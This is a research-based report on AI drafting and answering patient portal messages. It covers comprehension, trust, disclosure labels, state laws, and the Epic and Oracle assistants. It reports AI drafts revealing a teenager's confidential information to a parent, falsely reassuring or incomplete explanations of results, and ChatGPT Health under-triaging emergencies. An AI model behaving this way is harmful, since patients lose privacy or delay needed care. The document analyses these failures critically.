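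The closest direct test is *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026), which used hospital discharge letters. GPT-4 rewrote an invented Italian letter in simpler language, and 341 adults each read one of the two versions and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. Readers of the AI version had a median score of 4 out of 5, against 2 for the original. Among people with no healthcare background, the medians were 3.5 and 1.

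The two letters were almost the same length and had similar scores on an Italian readability formula (48.6 and 49.9). Clearer organisation and explanation may have helped readers in ways the formula does not measure, which is another reason to interpret the grade levels at NYU Langone cautiously.

The volunteers were not patients reading about their own illness, and about a quarter of those assigned a letter did not finish the comprehension questions. Hospitals also typically write discharge letters for other clinicians, so these letters have more room for simplification than portal replies, which already address the patient. The rewriting did not significantly help people identify the date of the follow-up appointment, either in this group or among 791 medical and nursing students who took a similar test. This limits its value for portal messages, where the most important information is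 often when to come in.

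## Whether AI drafting weakens patients' trust

Patients who understand a message may still not act on it if they don't trust the sender. In experiments, people rate a reply somewhat lower when they believe AI wrote it, even though they often prefer the AI's text. Most of these experiments used invented messages or other people's questions, so they provide little evidence about patients' trust in their own doctors.

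### How patients could lose trust

Suppose a woman learns from the portal that a scan has found a shadow on her lung. She writes to her doctor. The reply explains the next steps and adds, "I know how hard it is to wait for answers like this." AI drafted it, and the doctor read it and pressed send. Her trust could suffer in several ways:

- Later discovery: months afterwards she reads that her clinic uses AI drafts, and wonders whether the doctor meant that sentence or even noticed it.
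- An error: the reply gives the wrong date for her next scan, and she starts to doubt the rest of it.
- Feeling handled by a machine: she sees a label saying that AI helped, and concludes that her doctor had no time for her.
- A breach of confidentiality: the reply mentions an old diagnosis she has kept private, and her son, who helps her with the portal, reads it.

Many patients could be surprised to learn later that AI drafted their messages. In a survey at a safety-net health system (*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, 2026), 84% of respondents knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 47% had heard that it could summarise medical records. Only 5% of the people invited took part, so the true figures could be quite different. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (2025) mentions a patient who was disappointed to find that she had been writing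 to a chatbot and not a person, but this is a single anecdote.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) provides some support for the worry that patients will trust AI less. Survey respondents trusted AI less because it lacked empathy and accountability, though they valued its clear presentation and objective tone.

An error can damage trust only if the patient notices it, and patients may often miss it. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) points to a study in which reviewers flagged some AI answers as potentially harmful. Patients rated those answers highly and could not tell them apart from the safe ones.

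### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute for trust

Most studies ask patients whether they are satisfied with a message. Satisfaction is different from trust, which is a willingness to rely on someone whose advice you can't check, for instance by stopping a drug because your doctor says so, or by telling her how much you really drink. A patient can be pleased with a kind reply that is wrong, or annoyed by a blunt one from a doctor she trusts deeply.

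*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that satisfaction with a reply can differ from its quality. Thirty laypeople rated clinicians' original replies to 59 real questions from Stanford's records, along with new replies by an AI model. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. But the laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, while the clinicians who judged the same model's answers rated those about endocrinology highest for information and empathy.

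Length may explain some of the gap. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's averaged 1,471. Satisfaction was higher when clinicians wrote longer replies but did not clearly vary with the length of the AI's, which suggests that people mainly dislike very short answers. Linos, who has said that patients are more satisfied with AI's help, co-wrote the study. Its raters, however, had not asked the questions themselves and had no relationship with the clinicians who answered.

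Mishuris and colleagues point out that none of the studies in a 2026 review of AI in doctor-patient communication measured trust directly. They want health systems to use validated questionnaires about trust and compare the answers with whether patients write back to confirm the advice, follow it, or seek care elsewhere. A patient who phones to check an AI-assisted reply may trust her clinic less or may have received a confusing message, so these behaviors need careful interpretation.

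### The Duke experiment

The largest test of disclosure in patient messaging comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed Duke's patient advisory committee, a volunteer panel, and 1,455 of 2,511 members responded (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025).

The researchers invented three messages of rising seriousness: a request for a medication refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. For each one, physicians wrote the kind of reply they would normally send, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which two physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply appeared with a statement that a human had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement. Some of the statements were deliberately false. The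 three topics, two authors and three kinds of disclosure made 18 versions. Over three weeks, each participant received one randomly chosen version for each topic and rated it on five-point scales.

The AI's text scored higher than the physicians' by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for the reader felt. Disclosure had a smaller effect in the other direction. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when people were told that AI was the author than when they were told it was a human, and 0.09 points lower than when they were told nothing. Most people were satisfied in every group:

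| | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Text by AI | 85.0% |
| Text by a physician | 75.6% |
| Told a human wrote it | 82.0% |
| Told nothing | 81.0% |
| Told AI wrote it | 78.0% |

An average loss of 0.09 points could mean that one reader in 11 lowered their rating by a single point and nobody else changed theirs, or that a few readers lowered theirs by much more. The average doesn't show which happened, and a clinic would have more reason to worry about the second.

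The effect of the label did not clearly depend on who had written the text. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labelled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labelled as human (0.30 − 0.13). This result would favour the early adopters, but it rests on only six texts, one by AI and one by physicians for each topic, and other physicians might have written better replies. The finding about labels is more reliable because the same texts appeared with and without them.

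Cavalier and colleagues had expected readers to accept AI more easily in a message about a refill than in one about possible cancer. They found no significant difference, although they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect one. They also found no significant difference between telling readers that a human wrote the message and telling them nothing, and suggest that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI leaves most patients wrongly believing that a human wrote the message, and they may later find out.

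The experiment assigned labels at random, so it is good evidence that the label itself lowered satisfaction, but it is much weaker evidence about trust in a real clinic. The panel members were reading about somebody else's scan and had no history with the doctor in the story. Those who were told about the AI were told immediately, so the experiment did not test what critics fear most, which is patients finding out later. The people who responded were also older, better educated and more often white than those who did not, and panel members who volunteer to advise Duke may already think well of it.

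### Experiments that asked about trust itself

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, came closer to measuring trust. They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with a physician's reply and one from ChatGPT. Every participant read one question and one reply, was told that the author was either a physician or a chatbot, and answered five questions, including "How much do you trust this response?" The average answers, out of 5, were:

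| | Told a physician wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician's reply | 3.12 | 2.76 |

People rated either reply 0.36 points lower for trust when they believed a chatbot had written it. But they rated the chatbot's text 0.82 points higher than the physician's under either label. So they trusted the chatbot's reply more than the physician's even when both were correctly labelled.

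The text may matter so much because people can feel handled by a machine even when a human is writing. Trained coders rated how hurried replies from physicians and a chatbot seemed on a three-point scale, without knowing who had written each one. The physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The coders also found more signs of listening to the individual in the chatbot's replies. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, but clinicians with a full in-basket also have reasons to hurry.

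Excluding participants may have skewed the 0.36 penalty for the chatbot label. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed three checks, one of which was remembering who they had been told the author was. Of those kept, 978 had been told it was a physician and only 476 had been told it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal in size, far more people failed the checks in the chatbot group, perhaps because they missed the label and assumed a human author. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive to the label.

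A patient's trust in a reply can also differ from her trust in its sender. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises relevant research from outside medicine. In a study by Rae, readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but they thought writers who used AI were less qualified and less hard-working. Across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing the use of AI consistently lowered trust in people and organisations, though less among participants who already liked AI. A patient could therefore follow the advice in a message labelled as AI-drafted and still think less of the doctor who sent it. Over years of care, her opinion of the doctor could matter more than her opinion of one reply.

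These studies mostly tested labels that named either a human or a machine, whereas an AI-assisted reply involves both. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about documents that explain clinical trials to patients. Trust was highest when humans worked alone and lowest when AI did. Trust in an AI draft reviewed by a human would probably be between the two, so the figures for replies labeled as written by a chatbot may overstate how much an accurate label would reduce trust.

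*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025) reports a trial with real patients in an emergency eye service. Each patient read two explanations for going home, one by a clinician and one by GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They rated the clinician's explanation 0.33 points out of 5 higher for empathy, an exception to the pattern of AI text scoring higher. Their trust in the two texts and their intention to follow the advice were broadly similar, which is encouraging about the text itself. Because the patients didn't know who wrote each text, the trial cannot show how labelling the texts by author would have affected these results.

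### What patients guess, and which tasks they trust AI with

Without a label, most patients could not reliably tell that AI had written a message. In January 2023, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, showed 392 laypeople ten patients' questions, each with a reply from a clinician or from ChatGPT. The participants knew that five replies came from each source and could earn up to three dollars extra for correct answers. They correctly identified about 65% of each kind, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

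In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five older men judged whether a urologist or AI had written each reply, and they were right 59% of the time. Urologists had written two thirds of the replies, so the men would have done better by calling every reply human. They rated the replies they thought were human as more empathic, at 2.7 out of 5 against 2.1. Nobody had told them who wrote each reply, so the belief may not have caused the higher ratings. They may instead have assumed that a warm reply came from a person. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) cites stronger evidence that the belief affects ratings, from nine studies with 6,282 participants. People found identical AI replies more empathic and supportive when researchers attributed them to humans, though the studies tested emotional support, not medical care.

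Nov and colleagues also asked what people would trust a health chatbot to do. About 80% would trust it with logistical questions such as appointments, and 63% with advice on preventive care, but only 39% would trust its advice on diagnosing symptoms and 38% its advice on treatment. In the Duke experiment, by contrast, the seriousness of the topic made no clear difference. The two results may be compatible, because Nov and colleagues asked about chatbots in general, before most people had used one, while the Duke panel judged specific replies. People may object in principle to an AI treating them and still be satisfied with a specific reply.

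*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) found a similar divide in ratings of actual replies to people with cancer. When the question called for education, a panel of patients rated about 22% of both the physicians' and the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or worse. When it called for a medical decision, the panel gave those low ratings to 7% of the physicians' replies and 49% of the chatbot's. The panel also found the chatbot's replies to medical-decision questions much less complete, so the patients may have been right to trust those replies less.

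### Private details in replies about teenagers

A single message that breaches confidentiality could destroy a patient's trust. The risk is greatest for teenagers, who have a legal right to keep some of their care private from their parents. Portals offer parents separate accounts that show less of the record, but Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, cite research in which guardians used 64% to 76% of teenagers' own accounts.

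Suppose a mother signs in to the patient portal as her 16-year-old daughter and writes, "She's had headaches for two weeks. Do we need to come in?" The model uses the girl's medication list to draft a reply saying that headaches can be a side effect of the birth control pill she started in March. The mother did not know about the pill. A nurse who checks the draft for medical accuracy will find it accurate, and will catch the problem only if she also considers who will read it.

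*Large Language Model Responses to Adolescent Patient and Proxy Messages* (Tse, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17 at Stanford's children's hospital system. According to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024), proxies such as parents had sent 71% of the messages, and the model recognised 76% of those as coming from a proxy. Two of its 300 replies gave a caregiver confidential information that the caregiver had not asked for.

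Two cases are too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1,200 to one in 42. These were also unsent drafts, and a clinician might have stopped them. Tse told Healio that even a rate below 1% is a major issue for a health system that handles thousands of messages a week.

The consequences can extend beyond one family. *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies* cites evidence that adolescents who worry about confidentiality are less open with clinicians, and warns that they may go without care for infections, pregnancy or mental illness. Giving the model more of the chart makes drafts more accurate and complete, but it also increases the amount of confidential information they could reveal.

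### Whether to tell patients

Cavalier and colleagues make an ethical case for disclosure that does not depend on satisfaction scores. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where it comes from, and that hiding the AI would widen the gap in knowledge and power between clinicians and patients. They cite the White House's nonbinding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which says that people should know when an automated system is being used.

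There is also a practical case for labeling AI drafts. A label slightly lowers satisfaction with every message, while silence does no damage until a patient finds out. If the Duke figure of 0.09 points held in practice and one patient in five eventually discovered the AI, silence would do more damage on average only if those patients' satisfaction fell by more than 0.45 points each. Nobody has measured that loss. It could easily be larger for the woman with the shadow on her lung, because she would be reconsidering her doctor's honesty as well as one message. Hu and colleagues note that more health systems now bill for portal messages, which could increase the loss because a patient may resent paying for a reply that she later learns AI drafted.

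Some patients and clinicians, however, see no need for a label. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), an interview study about heart care, many participants called transparency essential to trust, but an AI developer said that patients don't need to know when a doctor consults a book or the internet. The comparison works for looking up a drug dose, but less well for a sentence of sympathy such as "I know how hard it is to wait", because a book isn't a message sent in the doctor's name.

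A more serious objection is that labels may achieve little. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues quote, argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients and that a full explanation may overwhelm them. If a clinic puts the same line under every message, patients will probably stop reading it.

A label that patients do read could also reduce their trust in good advice. Someone with a fever during chemotherapy might hesitate to go to the emergency department because "it was only the AI". The same label might lead the woman with the sore calf to phone and question a bad reply. A label would make patients safer only if it made them doubt dangerous messages more than sound ones, and a standard label cannot do that when patients can't tell which are which. Honesty is therefore a better reason for disclosure than safety.

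On present evidence, the argument for telling patients that AI drafted a message is stronger than the argument against, since the only drawback measured in this setting is small. Cavalier and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They also considered letting each patient choose whether to be told, which they think is ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

The wording of the label also matters. In a follow-up survey, 893 of the Duke participants ranked five possible labels. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the shortest, and Duke decided to use it. But the researchers did not test how this label affects satisfaction, and it overstates Dr. T.'s role if the AI wrote every word and the doctor only pressed send. Similarly, UC San Diego's label describes the message as edited by the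 physician, which is inaccurate if the physician sent the draft unchanged. A patient who finds out that a label was inaccurate may be angrier than one who never saw a label.

### What the law requires

The best-known law on the subject is the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information". These messages must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing, as Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) explains.

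The law does not apply if the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified healthcare provider". That exempts the ordinary use of AI drafts, so UC San Diego's label goes further than state law requires. The law still requires the disclaimer for a portal assistant that answers clinical questions by itself, where patients already know they are dealing with AI. It would also require the disclaimer if only an unlicensed office worker had read the draft.

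Lawmakers added the exemption late. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes the June 2024 version of the bill, which would still have required a label on reviewed messages but allowed the label to add that a human had reviewed them. In May, the board's staff had recommended supporting the bill partly because it would make patients more aware of how their care is delivered. The final version does not require that patients be told about the kind of AI message they are most likely to receive.

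The exemption makes sense if review turns the draft into the clinician's own message. The MedStar and Georgetown simulation gives reason to doubt that it does, because most physicians missed each planted error. The law requires the provider to read and review the message, but a hospital would find it hard to show that a provider who pressed send after five seconds had done so. State medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, and clinics and hospitals are subject to enforcement under the state's health code.

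Texas took a different approach in 2025. According to the American Medical Association, the state's Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment. The duty falls on the practitioner, so having a human involved does not remove it. Whether the law covers a message draft may depend on the draft's content. A draft that tells a patient to double her dose looks like a treatment recommendation, while one that gives the clinic's opening hours does not. Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* describes a broader Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, that adds disclosure requirements.

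Maine went further for mental health care in April 2026. Its law bars licensed professionals from using AI to make therapeutic communications and requires patients' consent for some of the uses it allows, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A therapist there could probably use AI to draft a note about an appointment, but not a reply to a patient who writes that she can't stop crying.

In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced over 280 bills on AI in health care, and 22 states enacted 33 of them, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Several require disclaimers. A health system operating in several states may find it simplest to label every AI-assisted reply, regardless of what its patients would prefer.

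## AI assistants that answer patients without a clinician's review

Since March 2026, patients at several US health systems have been able to ask medical questions of an AI in their patient portal and get immediate answers. No clinician reads the answers before the patient does, and with Epic's assistant the care team can't see them afterwards. Epic says that access to the patient's chart makes its assistant more accurate and safer. Patients who tried an early version liked it, but the researchers who surveyed them did not systematically check whether its answers were right.

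### What Emmie and Oracle's assistant do

Epic uses the name Emmie for all its patient-facing AI, including tools for billing and scheduling. The conversational version, Ask Emmie, appeared at a trade conference in March 2026. Sutter Health in California, which helped test it, began using it that month, and Community Health Network followed in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Reid Health (2026), which serves eastern Indiana and western Ohio, launched it in May after trying it with its own employees.

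Oracle's assistant is part of a new patient portal that became generally available in the US on 12 August 2026. It runs on models from OpenAI, according to Healthcare Dive. The table draws on Sutter Health's *Emmie*, Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal* and the launch statement by Oracle (2026):

| | Emmie at Sutter | Emmie at Reid | Oracle's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers | General health, finding and summarising chart information | The patient's care and results; a separate Symptom Checker for Reid's primary care patients | Diagnoses, results, treatment options, trends over time |
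| What it reads | Whatever the patient can see in Sutter's portal | The medical record, including clinicians' notes where available | The patient's Oracle record |
| How it directs patients to care | May suggest an appointment, but can't book one or message the care team | Symptom Checker recommends home care, an appointment, urgent care or emergency care | Encourages patients who want advice to consult their provider; can book visits |
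| Published warning | It can make mistakes; talk to your provider before health decisions | Contact your provider directly about urgent or serious concerns | AI writes the responses; call 911 or go to an emergency room in an emergency |

"Directing patients to care" mostly means telling them to contact someone. Trevor Berceau of Epic gave TechTarget an example of more direct help, in which a father asks about his son's pink eye and Emmie puts them in the queue for a video visit. None of these descriptions mentions alerting a nurse when a patient reports something dangerous and then closes the chat. Oracle does have a fixed response that directs patients to prevention resources or emergency support when their messages suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm.

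Emmie's access to the chart may also be more limited than it sounds. Epic says that Emmie draws on the patient's entire health history, but in the same article Reid's chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, mentions test results from the last 12 months. At Sutter, Emmie can't yet read records from other organisations, even linked ones. If the woman with the sore calf had her knee replaced at another hospital, Emmie would have that information only if her Sutter record included it.

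The two companies also say that their assistants do not give medical advice, but that limit is hard to keep. Oracle's *May 2026 (26.04.01)* (2026), a set of release notes, calls for answers that are "neutral, factual, and non-interpretive". Yet one sample question in Oracle's launch statement, "How am I managing my diabetes?", asks for interpretation.

Epic's portal can also host other companies' assistants. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes one that offers personalised guidance and same-day virtual primary care. K Health's chief executive told Newsweek, in the article the Miami Herald carried, that patients can sometimes see a doctor within 15 minutes. Quick access to a doctor limits the harm from a bad answer if the patient chooses to use it.

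### What changes without a reviewer

Removing the reviewer does less harm if reviewers miss most serious errors anyway, as physicians did in the MedStar and Georgetown simulation. But a nurse who reads a message can also check the rest of the chart, remember the patient or call her. With a portal assistant, the patient has to judge for herself the answer to a question she asked because she didn't know.

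The emergency warnings have the same weakness. Oracle's assistant tells patients to call 911 if they believe they are having an emergency. The woman with a fever during chemotherapy asked about Tylenol because she did not believe she was having one.

Patients also leave things out. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports experts' warning that a chatbot's accuracy often depends on how patients phrase a question and which details they include. A portal assistant has an advantage over a drafted reply because it can ask a follow-up question while the patient is still at the screen, as Reid's Symptom Checker does. But the woman with the sore calf might never open the Symptom Checker, because she thinks her question is about ice.

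Patients may trust an answer more than they should because it carries their health system's name. Siddiqui warns that free AI tools can "sound certain" when they are incomplete or wrong. An assistant in the portal could do the same, and patients might reasonably assume that their doctor had approved its answers. The health systems' messages about these assistants are mixed. Sutter tells patients to talk to their provider before making decisions, while in Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026), a Community Health Network executive says that patients can "take next steps with confidence".

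Finally, a wrong answer may leave no trace that a clinician would notice. Sutter does not store the chats in the legal medical record. Berceau told TechTarget that Epic is weighing the benefits of sharing them against patients' privacy. Privacy is a real concern because some patients might stop asking questions if doctors could read everything. In a Zocdoc survey that TechTarget cites, a quarter of patients preferred to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. A separate Epic product, now live at Ochsner Health, partly connects the chats to clinicians. Emmie talks with patients before an appointment and helps compile a list of topics for the physician, but this doesn't help patients whose chats persuaded them not to make an appointment.

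### How a true statement about a test result can mislead

Explaining test results is one of Emmie's main uses, according to Berceau, and here too an accurate answer can mislead.

Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a test to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. If a blood panel had 20 independent tests, the chance that a healthy person would have at least one abnormal result would be:

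1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An assistant that says slightly abnormal results are common and often harmless is therefore right.

Now take a hypothetical man of 63 whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is 12.9 g/dL. His laboratory's range is 13.5 to 17.5. He sees the red flag in his portal on a Friday evening and asks whether he should worry. An assistant might answer:

> Your haemoglobin is just below the normal range. Small differences like this are common and often aren't serious. Your doctor can go over the result with you at your next visit.

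Every sentence in the answer is true. But 18 months ago his haemoglobin was 15.2, and a fall of that size in a man his age can come from slow bleeding in the bowel, sometimes caused by cancer. His next visit is seven months away. He takes ibuprofen most days and has been unusually tired, but he mentioned neither because he was asking about his haemoglobin result.

A better answer would be:

> Your haemoglobin is only slightly low, but it has dropped from 15.2 to 12.9 in 18 months, and that drop needs an explanation. Please contact the clinic on Monday. Have you been more tired than usual, or noticed black or bloody stools? If you have bleeding, or feel faint or short of breath, get care now.

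To write this, the assistant needs the older result. If it could read only the last 12 months of the chart, it would miss the result of 15.2 and give the man the wrong answer, personalised with his own data. An assistant that never interprets results would avoid the false reassurance by giving him only the number and the range. He would then have to interpret them himself, and might assume that the clinic would have called if anything were wrong.

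The clinic also gets the result, so a good doctor may phone him whatever the assistant said. The assistant's answer matters most when the clinic is slow and a problem gets looked at because the patient is worried. A KFF Health News article, reprinted by POZ, describes a 76-year-old Milwaukee woman, Miller, who asked Anthropic's Claude about her blood results while waiting to hear from her doctor. Claude reported nothing alarming, and she wasn't anxious. Her doctor ordered a repeat test and an extra one that she had suggested, but only after four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages. Miller kept asking even though she felt reassured, but other patients might not follow up.

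### Studies of AI explanations

Patients need help with their results. Federal rules require health systems to release them almost immediately, often before a clinician has commented. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) notes that portals typically show laboratory values in tables designed for clinicians, often without separating near-normal results from important ones. *Many patients using patient portals may not fully understand results* (Lai and Pan, 2026) summarises a large study of people who viewed their results through a portal.

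The study closest to a test of Emmie took place at UC San Diego in July and August 2025. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, gave volunteers access to a test copy of MyChart that held their own records. The volunteers could pick any past test result and ask an assistant running on GPT-4.1 about it. Its prompt instructed the model to write at a sixth-grade reading level, rely only on the test results provided and never invent any.

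Of the 211 people who consented, 131 completed the survey. They gave the assistant an average of 81 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Asked how likely they were to recommend it, 61.5% answered 9 or 10 out of 10 and 17.7% answered 6 or less.

Epic cited a clinical trial when it promoted the work at its August 2025 user meeting, according to *‘This isn’t just hype’* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the paper describes a usability study with no comparison group. Christopher Longhurst, a co-author and an executive at UC San Diego Health, told Becker's that he had also been a participant and was "quite bullish". Several other authors work for Epic.

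Longhurst also suggested that the assistant could help bridge the digital divide, because people with less education rated it higher. Participants without a college degree rated their intention to use it again about half a point higher on a five-point scale than other participants did. But there were only about 23 of them, all volunteers, and their usability scores were no different from the others'.

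The study provides little evidence about safety. Members of the research team reviewed some answers for accuracy at the start, but nobody logged the answers or systematically looked for errors and unsafe advice. A participant could have given the highest rating to a dangerously reassuring explanation.

One of the paper's examples shows how that might happen. A patient had a colonoscopy after an abnormal stool test, and the pathology report described several polyps. The patient asked the assistant, "How much should I be worried about these polyps?" Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that one polyp was reassuringly benign but large enough to need continued surveillance. They think patients may need coaching on what to ask. This patient would have done better to ask when the next colonoscopy was due. Having the assistant mention follow-up without being asked seems simpler, since a patient who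 knew the right question would need less help.

Tai-Seale and colleagues say that Epic has since developed a much more thorough testing process. AI-generated personas of different ages and literacy levels hold thousands of simulated conversations with the assistant, another AI grades the answers for quality and safety, and people periodically audit the grader. Berceau told Newsweek that Epic also checks Emmie's output every day. These measures are sensible, but neither account gives an error rate. Simulated patients may also be more forthcoming than real ones. For example, a persona might mention fatigue when the man with low haemoglobin did not, giving the assistant a chance to respond to it.

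Studies of other tools have mostly measured clarity. In Colorado, researchers showed four patients ChatGPT's summaries of 30 radiology reports. In 108 of 118 responses, the patients said that the summary clarified the report. But the summaries sometimes gave a finding too much or too little emphasis, and in a few responses the patients indicated that they were more confused than before. Wrong emphasis is also the fault in the haemoglobin example, and a patient who finds the summary clear has no way to detect it.

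RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey at the University of California, San Francisco, that used invented cases and found that simplified reports improved understanding and reduced anxiety. Less anxiety is a benefit when the finding is harmless. To call it a benefit in general, researchers would also need to know whether people with serious findings stayed worried enough to act.

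Stanford's tool uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft explanations of imaging and lab results, which physicians review and can edit before sending, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results*. Radiology Business' *Primary care providers embrace AI-generated imaging results explanations* reports that nearly 85% of the clinicians who answered a survey found the tool easy to use, and 72% thought it particularly helpful for laboratory results. These clinicians could correct the text, so their ratings are weak evidence about explanations that go straight to patients.

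### How consumer chatbots judge urgency

Researchers have tested more directly how well consumer chatbots judge urgency. These chatbots are different products from Emmie and Oracle's assistant and had no access to patients' charts in the tests below, so their error rates do not apply to those two products.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever methods they normally would. They did worse than the models alone partly because they gave the models incomplete information.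 Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a reason for caution about Epic's testing process. The models in the study are now old, but better models still depend on the information people give them.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's dedicated health product with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to get an assessment in a day or two. Most physicians in the MedStar and Georgetown simulation missed the same condition. Scripted cases can be harder than ordinary questions, and the 52% applies only to emergencies, which make up a small share of what people ask.

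### Whether chart access makes patients safer

Some patients would ask ChatGPT if their portal had no assistant, as the vendors argue. A Gallup poll cited by Newsweek found that about a quarter of Americans have used AI for health information or advice. But other patients would have written to their clinic, and for them the assistant replaces a person.

The balance between these groups can decide whether an assistant does good or harm. Assume, purely for illustration, that 4% of a consumer chatbot's answers are unsafe, 2% of a portal assistant's and 1% of the clinic's:

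| What 1,000 users would have done otherwise | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ask a chatbot, 400 write to the clinic | 28 | 20 |
| 200 ask a chatbot, 800 write to the clinic | 16 | 20 |

In this example, the assistant helps only if more than a third of its users would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The real figures are unknown, but assistants can replace messages to staff. Community Health Network reported 73% fewer billing messages in its in-baskets after adopting Emmie, according to Fierce Healthcare. That drop is welcome for billing, but the same drop in messages about symptoms could be good or bad, depending on which patients stopped writing.

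The vendors' claim that chart access improves safety would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run the same model twice on each of a set of real patients' questions, once with the chart and once without. Clinicians who could see the full record, but didn't know which answers had used it, would then judge how urgent each problem was and whether each answer reflected that urgency. Using the same model would isolate the chart's effect, which the Mayo Clinic's comparison of drafting systems could not do. The test could also include a consumer chatbot connected to the patient's records, which OpenAI and Anthropic now offer.

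Such a test would show whether the chart improves answers. To find out whether patients come to less harm, a health system would have to turn the assistant on for some randomly chosen patients before others and compare how long people with serious conditions waited for care. The comparison should include patients who never contacted the clinic, because false reassurance could have kept them away.

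### Medical device rules and AI-run visits

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Sutter states on its page, in almost the same words, that Emmie is not intended for any of these purposes, so the disclaimer reads as a legal position as much as a warning to patients. The disclaimer doesn't settle whether Emmie is a medical device, because regulators can also infer intended use from a product's design and from how the company promotes it.

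The Act exempts some software, but the exemptions do not fit these assistants well. One covers software that displays a patient's records, as long as its purpose is not to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Another covers some software that supports medical decisions, but only when the user is a health professional who can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which rules out a patient asking about her own results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been more lenient with symptom checkers. In its 2022 guidance on device software, it said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for tools that ask about symptoms and recommend a type of care facility.

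In *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, Diaz (2026) reported in October that the company was looking at using AI agents for such visits to help health systems reduce appointment delays. A routine visit often ends with a decision, such as raising the dose of a blood pressure drug or ordering no more tests. If the agent made that decision, Epic could hardly claim that it gives no medical advice. If a doctor had to approve it, the doctor would again be checking an AI's work under time pressure, with a whole visit to review instead of a paragraph.

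## What has been measured in live use

Hospitals have been sending patients AI-assisted replies since 2023, long enough for some of the feared harms to have appeared. But the published studies of live use mostly measure how often clinicians start from a draft, how long they take to reply and how they find the work. The studies don't follow what happens to patients, so they can't confirm the harms or rule them out.

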